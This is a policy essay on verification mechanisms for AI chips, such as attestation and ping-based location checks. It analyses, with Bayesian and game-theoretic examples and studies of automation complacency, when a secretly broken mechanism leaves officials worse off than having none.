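# When a Secretly Broken Compute Verification Mechanism Is Worse Than Having None

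## How AI chips report on themselves, and how the reports can be secretly false

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia leads. Governments treat chips as a point of control over AI because training a leading model can take more than 100,000 of them, only a few firms can make them, and they can't be copied like software. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers get around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

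A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. Researchers propose that such mechanisms could help enforce export rules and help rival states check that each keeps to a future agreement limiting AI. The Chip Security Act, which a committee of the US House of Representatives passed in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia will make some foreign cloud companies run its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

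A mechanism like this can fail without anyone noticing. A cheater who has defeated it can keep producing clean reports, which show no violation whether or not there is one, until somebody finds out. Officials who trust those reports may drop other precautions in the meantime. Whether this leaves them worse off than having no mechanism depends partly on what the reports can prove.

### Attestation

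Attestation is a report signed with a secret key held in the chip, stating the chip's identity and condition to someone elsewhere. It comes from cloud computing. A company that rents a GPU in somebody else's data centre wants evidence, before it uploads anything confidential, that the hardware is genuine and that the data centre's owner cannot read its memory. Two technical papers, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *EnclaveX* (2026), describe Nvidia's version, which goes roughly like this:

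1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. More certificates sit above this one, in a chain that ends at a root certificate, which Nvidia signs for itself.
2. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the report, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
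3. The chip puts that number into a report together with measurements of its own state, and signs the report. (The signing key is one that the chip generates at start-up. The permanent key signs a certificate for it.)
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root, asks an online Nvidia service whether any of them has lost its validity, and then checks the signature on the report.

The scheme relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but only a holder of the secret key can make. The random number prevents anyone from passing off a saved reply as new, because the saved reply would contain an old number and fail the check.

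If all four steps succeed, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity and state has just responded. On the newer Blackwell generation, the check can cover a machine with several GPUs because Nvidia also encrypts the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The measurements cover only the software loaded at launch. They do not show who later sends work to the machine, what the work is for, or where the machine is. The whole chain also ends in Nvidia's signature. An American export official may accept that, but a Chinese official checking American compliance with a treaty would have to trust an American company to certify the evidence. The reports are also trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. Researchers have published attacks on attestation, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting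 for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key.

### Ping-based location verification

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel between it and "landmark" servers, whose locations are known. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

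Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It may well be much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and these delays make the chip look further away than it is. The method therefore gives a maximum distance, which can rule places out but cannot pinpoint the chip.

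*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, real network data give a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance is 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers much of China but also all of Japan, so the slow reply cannot show whether the chip was smuggled. IAPS would treat it as grounds for an investigation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further, suggesting that the regulator could assume the chip is in a forbidden country if the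 measurement cannot exclude that country.

This puts the burden on the chip's owner and defeats the crudest form of cheating, answering slowly. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about a reply that arrives faster than it should. A regulator could prevent this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 10-millisecond reply would then allow a distance of 1,500 km. But in trials with real landmarks, IAPS found that this stricter rule would often fail honest chips, perhaps more than half the time. The fibre figure is more practical, but it assumes that the signal travelled through fibre.

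The landmarks must also be trustworthy. The ping locates whatever device holds the key, which is sure to be the chip only as long as the key cannot leave it. So a location report that shows no problem is no more reliable than the attestation it depends on.

Even a correct location report covers less than an official might want. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method can't locate a chip during shipping and storage, before it is plugged in. The paper also separates three questions that are easy to confuse: where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. Suppose a chip sits in an approved data centre in Malaysia and a company in Shanghai rents it over the internet. The location report is correct. An official who takes it as evidence that no Chinese company is using the chip has misread it. That misreading is a real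 problem, but it can happen without anyone breaking the mechanism.

### Four conditions

The argument about secret breaks turns on comparing four situations, and it goes wrong quickly if they blur.

With *no mechanism*, the chips send no reports. With a *working* mechanism, cheating usually produces a bad report or a missing one. An *openly weak* mechanism is one that everyone concerned knows is easy to defeat. Satellite positioning is the standard example. IAPS cites researchers who falsified a GPS position for about $200, and advises against relying on such methods alone. A mechanism is *secretly broken* when some party can cheat while still producing clean reports, and those who rely on the mechanism don't know this.

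In an example with invented figures, an official has to decide whether a foreign company may buy more chips. From what she knows of the trade, she puts the chance that the company has already diverted its last shipment at 20%. The example assumes that a working mechanism catches 95% of diversions and never accuses an honest company, and that anyone who wants to can fool an openly weak one. Wherever there is a mechanism, its reports come back clean. Out of 100 such companies, 80 are honest and send clean reports, and a working mechanism misses one of the 20 that cheat. After a clean report from a working mechanism, the official should therefore put the chance that the chips are gone at 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

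| Condition | What the official receives | Her estimate that the chips are gone | The correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Working | A clean report | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Openly weak | A clean report | 20% | 20% |
| Secretly broken | A clean report | 1.2% | 20% |

The two estimates differ only in the last row, where the mechanism is secretly broken. An official with no mechanism, or with one she knows is useless, is badly informed but knows it, so she has good reason to send an inspector. With a secretly broken mechanism, she is just as badly informed but feels nearly certain. She can't discover her mistake from the report, because an honest company would send the same one.

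Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, mainly because people can know that a mechanism is beatable without knowing whether anyone has beaten it. Ping-based verification is in this position now. Avellar and Grunewald write that determined actors can evade it, yet rate its effectiveness as high, because they think a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion harder, even if evasion remains possible. An official who has read them properly would not use the 1.2%. If she allows a one-in-four chance that any cheating company has a secret way round the mechanism, her estimate after a clean report rises to about 6.7%. That is still well short of 20%, so she remains overconfident if the break is real, but less so. The more seriously people take the possibility of a break, the less they will misplace their trust.

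A mechanism is openly weak only if the people relying on it know about the weakness. If a chip company's engineers know that a feature is easy to fool but the ministry reading the feature's reports does not, the mechanism is not openly weak for the ministry's purposes.

### What has broken, and who knows about it

A verification mechanism can be broken on one chip or on a million. Defeating a chip's physical protection takes laboratory work, which must be repeated for each chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. A government that can fake the reports of only a dozen chips has not gained much, because the stakes begin at about thousands of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale AI computing as thousands of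 chips running for several months.

A break of a whole product line is far more serious. Chips of one model share a design, firmware and a certificate chain, so a hidden flaw in any of these may be in every unit sold. Ansari considers this the graver threat from states, because someone who plants a weakness at the design, packaging or foundry stage compromises an entire production run. Chips also share the landmark servers. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of the landmarks was enough to shift an estimated position by about 700 km, which in some border regions is enough to make a chip in a forbidden location appear to be in a legal one.

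It also matters who knows about a break. If only one state's intelligence service does, it has good reason to use the break sparingly and tell nobody, so the break could plausibly last for years. During that time, the mechanism would still catch ordinary smugglers who don't know about the break. Those catches would make the mechanism look sound, but they are evidence only of how well it works against smugglers.

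If the trick circulates among smugglers instead, more people use it, more chips go missing, and more people can talk or slip up. IAPS expects that some adversaries will miscalculate and give a plainly false location. A break that many people share will probably come out sooner, and the mechanism will then be known to be weak. There is no record of broken chip mechanisms to test this against, so it remains a guess about incentives, though a fairly safe one.

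IAPS sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. Some spend little and are very afraid of discovery. Others, such as shell companies with ties to a hostile government, spend more but still want to stay hidden. "Openly adversarial" attackers, such as rogue states, spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A state cheating on an AI agreement fits none of these descriptions well, because it would have a state's budget but also a strong need for secrecy. That combination makes it conceivable that an attacker could break the security of a product line and keep the break secret for a long time.

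### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari grades twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requires R&D, and speculative. Location checks and attestation each get two grades, depending on who the opponent is. Ping-based location tracking in software is near-term, while location checks built into hardware with strong tamper resistance require R&D. Attestation that builds on existing commercial features is near-term, but "governance-grade" attestation, which would have to hold up against a state with the chip in its own laboratory, requires R&D. For comparison, physical inspection of data centres is deployable today.

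The split exists because chip designers built these features to protect users' secrets from outsiders in cloud data centres. In arms control or export enforcement, the user is the suspect and has physical possession of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different kind of threat model and list tamper resistance among the open research problems.

Ping-based tracking is the easy half, and estimates of how soon it could be ready have shortened quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it highly feasible within two to four years, with relatively low precision. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald say it could be in place within about a year. They report a rudimentary but successful prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip, and say that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. They estimate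 that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial compared with the profits on the chips.

There has been less progress on the hard half of the problem. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, ranging from chip features to national intelligence. They conclude that the layers relying on chips or on devices attached to them "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. They think the problems are solvable and outline a plausible approach to each one they identified. But new hardware takes years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which would count the computations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and then another four years before enough of the chips in use have it.

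The version that governments can deploy soon works against smugglers, but one that would work against a determined state is years further off. A government that deploys the early version and relies on it against such a state risks misplaced trust. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore adversaries may create "a false sense of security" and delay better alternatives. He suggests a modest standard for states, in which chips need not be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves evidence someone can find later, as in nuclear inspections. This would not prevent a secret break, but it could shorten the time the break stays secret, as long as someone still examines the chips.

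## When trusting a false report does more harm than having no report

A clean report is evidence of honesty only if a cheater would find it harder than an honest company to produce one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of that evidence. The official in the earlier example started from a 20% chance of cheating and a 95% detection rate. To make her mechanism a little more realistic, add false alarms: it also gives 2% of honest companies a bad report. (The figures in this and the following examples are invented.)

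Suppose 200 of 1,000 such companies are cheating. If the mechanism works, 10 of the cheaters and 784 of the 800 honest companies send clean reports, so a clean report lowers the chance that a company is cheating from 20% to about 1.3%. If cheaters have secretly broken the mechanism and their reports come out clean as often as those of honest companies, 196 of the 980 clean reports come from cheaters, and a clean report leaves the chance at 20%.

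If she allows a 10% chance that cheaters have a secret way through, then a cheater's chance of a clean report is 14.3% (nine parts of 5% to one part of 98%), and her estimate after a clean report should be about 3.5%. In general, let p be the prior chance of cheating, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the chance of a secret break. A cheater sends a clean report with probability

m = (1 − b)(1 − d) + b(1 − f)

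and the chance of cheating after a clean report is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Repeating the check helps less than one might expect. If the official trusts the mechanism completely and treats misses as independent, three clean reports in a row lower her estimate of the chance of cheating to about 1 in 30,000. If she allows a 10% chance that the mechanism is broken, no number of clean reports can lower her estimate below 2.4%, because a cheater with a reliable trick passes as often as an honest company does. A single clean report should even make her slightly more suspicious of the mechanism, raising the chance of a break from 10% to about 12%, because a broken mechanism gives clean reports more often than a working one.

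Nobody has a good way to estimate b, but Baker and colleagues give reasons not to put it near zero. On-chip verification uses the same chip to do the AI work and to check it, so tightening security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which chip companies don't want to do. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely hire leading research labs to attack their products. Companies that do pay outsiders for finding flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A government that wanted to buy such a flaw and keep it secret could presumably pay a lot more.

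### Why free information shouldn't hurt

A well-known theorem implies that the official would not be safer without a report just because it might be worthless. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who reasons correctly never lowers their expected utility by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

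The proof compares choosing one act now with choosing an act after seeing the report. For each possible report, the decision maker picks whatever is best given that report. This is at least as good, given that report, as the single act she would have chosen blind. Averaging over all the reports preserves the advantage. In the notation of *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, lightly adapted, with EU for expected utility,

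Σ P(report) × max EU(act | report) ≥ max Σ P(report) × EU(act | report).

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each US state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime nationwide, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s. If adding random noise to one source's reports reproduces another source, the first source is at least as useful as the second for any decision. A mechanism that might be broken is equivalent to a working mechanism with this kind of noise added. Someone who knows the odds that it is broken is therefore at least as well off with it as with no mechanism, though no better off than with a working one.

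Suppose the official loses 1 unit for each inspection and 20 for each missed diversion, and that an inspection always finds missing chips in time to recover them. She should inspect whenever the chance of cheating is above 5%. With no mechanism, she inspects all 100 companies and loses 100 units. With a mechanism she knows works, she inspects only after bad reports, which leads to about 21 inspections and one missed diversion, for a total loss of about 41 units.

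If she correctly allows for a 10% chance of a break, her estimate after a clean report is 3.5%, which is still below the threshold, so she skips those inspections and the average cost is 76. If the chance of a break is 30%, her estimate after a clean report is 7.7%, so she keeps inspecting everyone at a cost of 100, and the mechanism neither helps nor harms her. With the same 30% chance of a break, a colleague who still believes 1.3% would skip the inspections, and his average cost would be 147 overall and 394 when the mechanism is actually broken.

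### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof, as Ahmed and Salow set it out, assumes that looking at the evidence is free and does not affect anything the decision's success depends on. It also assumes that the person looking revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The cost of landmark servers and firmware is small enough to ignore here, but the other premises are more doubtful.

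The trusting colleague violates the assumption about Bayes' rule because he has left a possibility out of his calculation. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, think wishfully or fail to imagine what might be going on. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) extends decision theory to cover errors in processing information. These errors include taking a clean report at face value and never considering that the mechanism might be broken.

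Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is stranger, because the person can foresee her mistake. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a person who glances at it can judge the position only to within one step either way. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same bet on even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on even and loses. Every glance misleads her in this way, and she knows beforehand that it will. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this, but a government can be in a similar position even if it doesn't. If the government can foresee that its officials will trust clean reports too much, and can't train them out of it, it has a reason to refuse the reports even when they are free.

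Some writers assume that misplaced trust will be rare, which is reasonable for an openly weak mechanism but fails for a secretly broken one. Baker (2023) states this assumption in a footnote to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that experts examine high-stakes verification systems so closely that people will probably recognise a weak one as weak.

Baker's history of nuclear treaties is somewhat reassuring, since the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, though a break that was still secret would not appear in that record. An earlier system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, though every programme the system missed ended or came to light before it produced a weapon.

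#### When the other side responds

Good's theorem suits evidence like a weather forecast, because the weather doesn't change depending on who reads the forecast, whereas a cheater adapts to whoever is checking. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, treats inspection as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

In games, extra information can hurt the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Olbrich and Jost, 2014) gives the example of games in which moving first is an advantage, where the second player is worse off for being able to see the first player's move. A familiar case is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who sees the other throw his steering wheel out of the window has to swerve, but throwing it out would be pointless if the other driver couldn't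 see it.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that examples in which better information hurts a player compare two different games. If one player's information improves within a single larger game, and nobody else's information changes, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium (where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy). So the harm comes from the other players knowing that the player is better informed.

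Secret intelligence fits Neyman's condition better than chip reports do, because governments would set up chip reporting openly, by law or treaty. A rival who knows that American officials read the reports, and knows how to fake them, can plan his cheating around the precautions the officials drop. He may even sign an agreement he would have refused if he had expected to keep it. Theory doesn't settle how often this harm outweighs the benefits. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helps every player, only the one who gets it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody.

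An official who trusts the mechanism will also lower the 20% estimate in the Bayes example before any report arrives, because a good mechanism should deter some cheating. O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* uses this reasoning to explain why suspicious evidence from a good system can be hard to interpret, because the rival would probably not have dared to cheat. If the mechanism is secretly broken, the same reasoning makes the official's error worse. Suppose she thinks deterrence has cut the chance of cheating from 20% to 5%. A clean report then lowers her estimate to about 0.3%. But the mechanism does not deter a rival who knows how to beat it, so the right figure is still 20%, or more if the cover of clean reports tempts him to cheat. She will probably also check less. One of the paradoxes in Wittman (1989), *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving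 Imperfect Detection*, is that the better a verification technology is, the less often its owner will use it. Checking less saves money if the technology works, but it also gives her fewer chances to discover that it doesn't.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes how true information can do harm. In its model, people own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two futures, and they insure each other by trading these claims. If someone announces before trading opens which future will occur, claims on the other become worthless and it is too late to insure. Hirshleifer concludes that a risk-averse community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet, unless the news improved production enough to make up for the loss.

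Something similar could happen with AI. Two states that don't know which of them is ahead might both accept a limit as insurance, until chip reports show the leader that it doesn't need one. Even a mechanism that worked perfectly would have this drawback. It makes a working mechanism less valuable, but it doesn't support the claim that a secretly broken one is worse than none.

#### When officials have to act on the report

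Good's proof also assumes that the official is free to ignore the report. A law can take that freedom away, for example by requiring an export agency to approve any sale to a company whose earlier chips send clean location reports. An official who suspected a break would then have to approve the sale as though she believed the 1.3% figure.

The Chip Security Act stops short of this, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The bill would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, but not to report that they had found none. It was still before Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

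There are good reasons to bind officials to a fixed response. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a nuclear test limit between two states, Blue and Red. Blue's instruments are noisy, and Red would like to violate the limit if it could get away with it. Blue can deter Red by committing itself to challenge every reading above a certain threshold. Once Red has decided to comply, though, Blue would rather stop challenging, because any further challenge would be a damaging false accusation. If Red expected Blue to stop, it would violate the limit. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of binding announcement "leadership".

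Weissenberger finds cases where the commitment does more harm than good. Suppose Red will certainly comply unless it is the kind of state that needs deterring, a false accusation destroys half the value of a kept treaty, and the deterrent threshold produces false accusations in 10% of cases. Blue then loses an average of 5% of the treaty's value by verifying. If the chance that Red needs deterring is below 5%, Blue does better not to verify.

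Binding rules deter cheating, but they remove the freedom to ignore a report. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile for reports of violations. A binding promise to relax restrictions after clean reports can also be useful, since companies may accept a mechanism only if it gets them their chips. But such a promise greatly helps a cheater who has secretly broken the mechanism, because it requires relaxing restrictions even after a false clean report.

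### The break-even probability

Misplaced trust, a responsive rival or a rigid rule can each make a mechanism harmful. Whether one does depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the gain.

Let G be the gain from a working mechanism compared with having none. It includes the cheating that the mechanism stops and the savings on precautions that officials no longer need. Let R, the reliance loss, be the harm that gets through because people trusted a secretly broken mechanism and dropped precautions or made concessions. Let D, the residual benefit, be whatever good the broken mechanism still does. If the probability of a secret break is b, the mechanism's average net value is

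(1 − b)G − b(R − D).

This is zero when G = b(G + R − D), so the break-even probability is

b* = G / (G + R − D).

If the chance of a break is above b*, having the mechanism is worse on average than having none. With G = 10, R = 50 and D = 5, b* is 10/55, or about 18%. The mechanism is then worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 if the chance of a break is 10%, and 7 − 13.5 = −6.5 if it is 30%.

All this assumes that R is greater than D. If R is less than or equal to D, a broken mechanism is no worse than none, a working one is better than none, and no value of b can make the average negative. The table keeps G at 10 and D at 5.

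| Reliance loss R | Break-even probability b* |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | none: never worse than no mechanism |
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 2% |

If relying on a false report does enough harm, even a small chance that the mechanism is secretly broken makes it worse than having none. This is the main reason to estimate the size of each reliance effect, not just show that it could happen.

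The same formula applies to the official with 100 companies. If she trusts the reports, a working mechanism cuts her costs from 100 to about 41, so G is about 59. If the mechanism is secretly broken, she misses 19.6 diversions on average, which makes R 392. She still saves 98 inspections even though the reports are false, so D is 98. The break-even probability is then 59/(59 + 392 − 98), or about 17%. An official who reasoned correctly would stop skipping inspections at the same probability.

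Only secret breaks count towards b, because R disappears once everyone knows about the break. Reliance affects both sides of the formula. An official who uses the reports only to decide where to add inspections, and never to drop any, has no reliance loss. But she also gives up the savings from dropping inspections, which may make up much of G.

#### What a broken mechanism is still good for

Most of D usually comes from smugglers who still fear detection because they don't know about the break. Weissenberger calls such rivals "deterrables", as distinct from compliers and violators, whose behavior doesn't depend on the chance of detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines a proposed family of secure devices for AI chips, argues that simple location checks could detect illegal resale and so discourage buyers from attempting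 it. It adds that verification alone cannot stop a determined actor who already has the chips, and that it works only when backed by a threat of enforcement, such as blocking further sales. D therefore also shrinks if officials are so pleased with the clean reports that they stop following up the bad ones.

D could therefore plausibly match R if the government is mainly worried about ordinary smuggling. But if its main worry is one rival state with a large secret AI project, catching a few hundred smuggled chips elsewhere would do little to compensate.

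#### What makes up the reliance loss

R is a sum over the separate reliance effects, such as looser exports or fewer inspections. For each one,

reliance loss = a × h × t

where a is the attributable share, meaning the part of the relaxation that would not have happened without the mechanism, h is the harm per year that the whole relaxation would let through if the mechanism were broken, and t is the exposure time, in years, until someone discovers the break and restores the precaution. Suppose a government halves its inspections, half of that cut is due to the mechanism, the whole cut would do 10 units of harm a year, and the break lasts four years. That contributes 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 20. If looser exports add 0.2 × 30 × 5 = 30, R comes to 50.

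A precaution that disappears after a mechanism arrives may have been disappearing already. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that confidence in satellites and other remote sensing led the United States, by the late 1960s, to discuss arms limits that would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. If so, much of the change was due to that confidence. But the conservative think tank was making a case against relaxed verification, and the cost of the arms race and the fear of war were also pushing Washington towards talks, so the order of events alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

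The product h × t is simple only if the harm stops when the precaution returns, and often it won't. Suppose chips leak at 1,000 a year for two years before anyone notices, and each is useful for five years. By the time of discovery, the 2,000 chips have done 2,000 chip-years of work and have another 8,000 ahead. Ending the exposure prevents further leaks but does not bring back the chips. The simplest correction is to let h include all the later harm that a year of exposure causes, which here is 5,000 chip-years.

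Some harm isn't proportional to time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces a "critical time", the maximum time inspectors can take to detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. If a rival needs only eight months of secret computing to gain a lasting advantage, discovering the break after two years is little better than discovering it after ten. The formula then needs a fixed loss at the critical time instead of one that grows each year.

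### Bad luck and bad choices

A mechanism can be worse than none in expectation or worse than none as things turn out. With G = 10, R = 50, D = 5 and a 10% chance of a break, the mechanism has an expected value of +4.5, so adopting it is a good choice. If it turns out to be broken, the result is a loss of 45, which is worse than having no mechanism, but that alone doesn't make the choice a mistake. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about Good's theorem. A free tip may mislead you, and under the theorem listening is better only in expectation, given what you believed beforehand.

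A government that adopts the mechanism when the chance of a break is 30% has made a bad choice, even though nothing goes wrong seven times out of ten. After a scandal, investigators may treat the break as having been obvious, while an uneventful decade can make a bad choice look sound. In either case, a fair judgment depends on whether the estimates of b and R were reasonable at the time, and whether officials relied on the reports no more than those estimates justified.

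### What would have happened without it

Each quantity in the break-even formula is measured against a world with no mechanism, so the answer depends on what we assume about that world. So far, we have assumed that without the mechanism the official would inspect all 100 companies, which few agencies could afford to do. The next table changes only that assumption. With the mechanism, she still trusts it and inspects only after bad reports.

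| Without the mechanism she would inspect | Cost with none | Cost if it works | Cost if secretly broken | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 companies | 100 | 41 | 394 | 17% |
| 25, chosen at random | 325 | 41 | 394 | 80% |
| None | 400 | 41 | 394 | never worse |

The mechanism, the break and her trust are the same in every row, but the number of people she would have inspected without the mechanism changes. If she would have inspected everyone, a one-in-five chance of a break is enough to make the mechanism worse than having none. If she could have done only 25 inspections, the chance has to be about four in five. If she would have inspected nobody, she had no precaution to drop, and even the broken mechanism is slightly better than none because its random false alarms occasionally flag a cheater.

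People who argue about chip mechanisms often don't say what they are comparing them with. A critic may have in mind frequent inspections and tight export limits, while a supporter may assume that inspectors hardly ever visit and chips get past export limits anyway. They could agree on every fact about the hardware and still disagree about whether to use it. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the mechanism, which may be neither of these. Without chip reports, a government might ban exports outright, or give in to commercial pressure and sell the chips with no checks. For a treaty, the likely alternative may be no treaty, in which case a pause that a rival secretly violates should be compared with an open race, not with a pause that everyone keeps.

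## Whether people drop other precautions when a safeguard seems to work

The size of the reliance loss depends on how much officials relax other precautions because they trust the mechanism. Governments have not yet relied on chip reports, so the evidence comes from other settings, mainly flight simulators, hospitals and roads.

A safeguard that seems to work can have two effects that are easily confused. *Risk compensation* is taking more risk because one feels protected, as when a driver speeds up after putting on a seat belt, or a government sells more chips abroad because the chips report their location. *Automation complacency* is checking less because a machine is checking, as when a pilot stops looking at the gauges because an alarm will sound if something goes wrong, or a government sends out fewer inspectors because the chips report their location. Compensation is usually a choice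 made for some benefit, such as a faster journey or more sales, while complacency can set in without anyone deciding on it.

A common measure of either effect is the offset, the share of the safeguard's benefit that the change in behaviour cancels. Even a small offset can make a broken safeguard harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver has a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road each year, and that a seat belt would halve it to 5. Feeling safer, he drives 20% more dangerously, so his actual risk is 6. He has lost a fifth of the belt's benefit but is still much safer than without it. If the buckle is secretly defective, however, his risk is 12, higher than the 10 he would have faced had he never had a belt. With a full offset, his risk would be 10 with a sound belt and 20 with a defective one. So a study showing that a safeguard saved lives despite some offset gives little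 reassurance about one that may be secretly broken.

### Checking less because a machine is checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of those people noticed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were noticing substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with a changing one. When monitoring for malfunctions was the only task, people did it very well, and whether the reliability was constant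 or changing made no difference.

A chip mechanism that sends clean reports month after month is about as consistent as a machine can be. People stopped checking under these conditions, but only when they had other work to do. An office whose only job is verification might stay alert, while a licensing office with a thousand applications to process probably wouldn't.

Because everyone in that comparison had some automation, it can't show how people would have done with none. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 students, and Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Each student flew eight simulated flights with 100 events that called for pressing a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events, except for six that it failed to mention. They knew that the aid could miss things and that the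 gauges were always right. Students without the aid overlooked 0.18 of those six events on average, or 3%. Students with it overlooked 2.44, or 41%. (The report elsewhere gives a figure that implies 35%, but its totals add up only with 2.44.)

On average, the students with the aid underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. But those who overlooked more events were more likely to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility. The official in the earlier examples does well as long as she puts the right probability on a secret break. These students relied on the aid even though they didn't overestimate it, so getting the probability right may not be enough.

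Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as an alarming sign for modern cockpit design. Students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right. They gave 2.3 fewer on the events it failed to announce and 3.9 fewer on the six where it gave a wrong instruction, which they often followed even though the gauges contradicted it. Relying on the aid therefore cancelled about 55% of the 11.2-response gain, or about 20% if only the unannounced events count.

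A secretly broken mechanism gives no warning of the rival's cheating, so the 11.2 disappears and only the lost vigilance remains. The relevant comparison is therefore on the events the aid failed to announce. Students without the aid caught 97% of these events, and students with it caught 59%. Having the aid made them miss about 39% of the events they would otherwise have caught.

Skitka then put some of 144 more students in two-person crews, trained some to verify every instruction, and explained the bias to others. None of this significantly reduced the number of events they overlooked, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Explaining the bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59. It may be easier to teach people to question a machine's instructions than to notice events it fails to report. Alberdi (2009), writing about alerting systems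 in health care, argues that "over-reliance" is partly a misleading name for errors like these, because they have several causes and training doesn't address all of them.

### AI aids and the loss of skill

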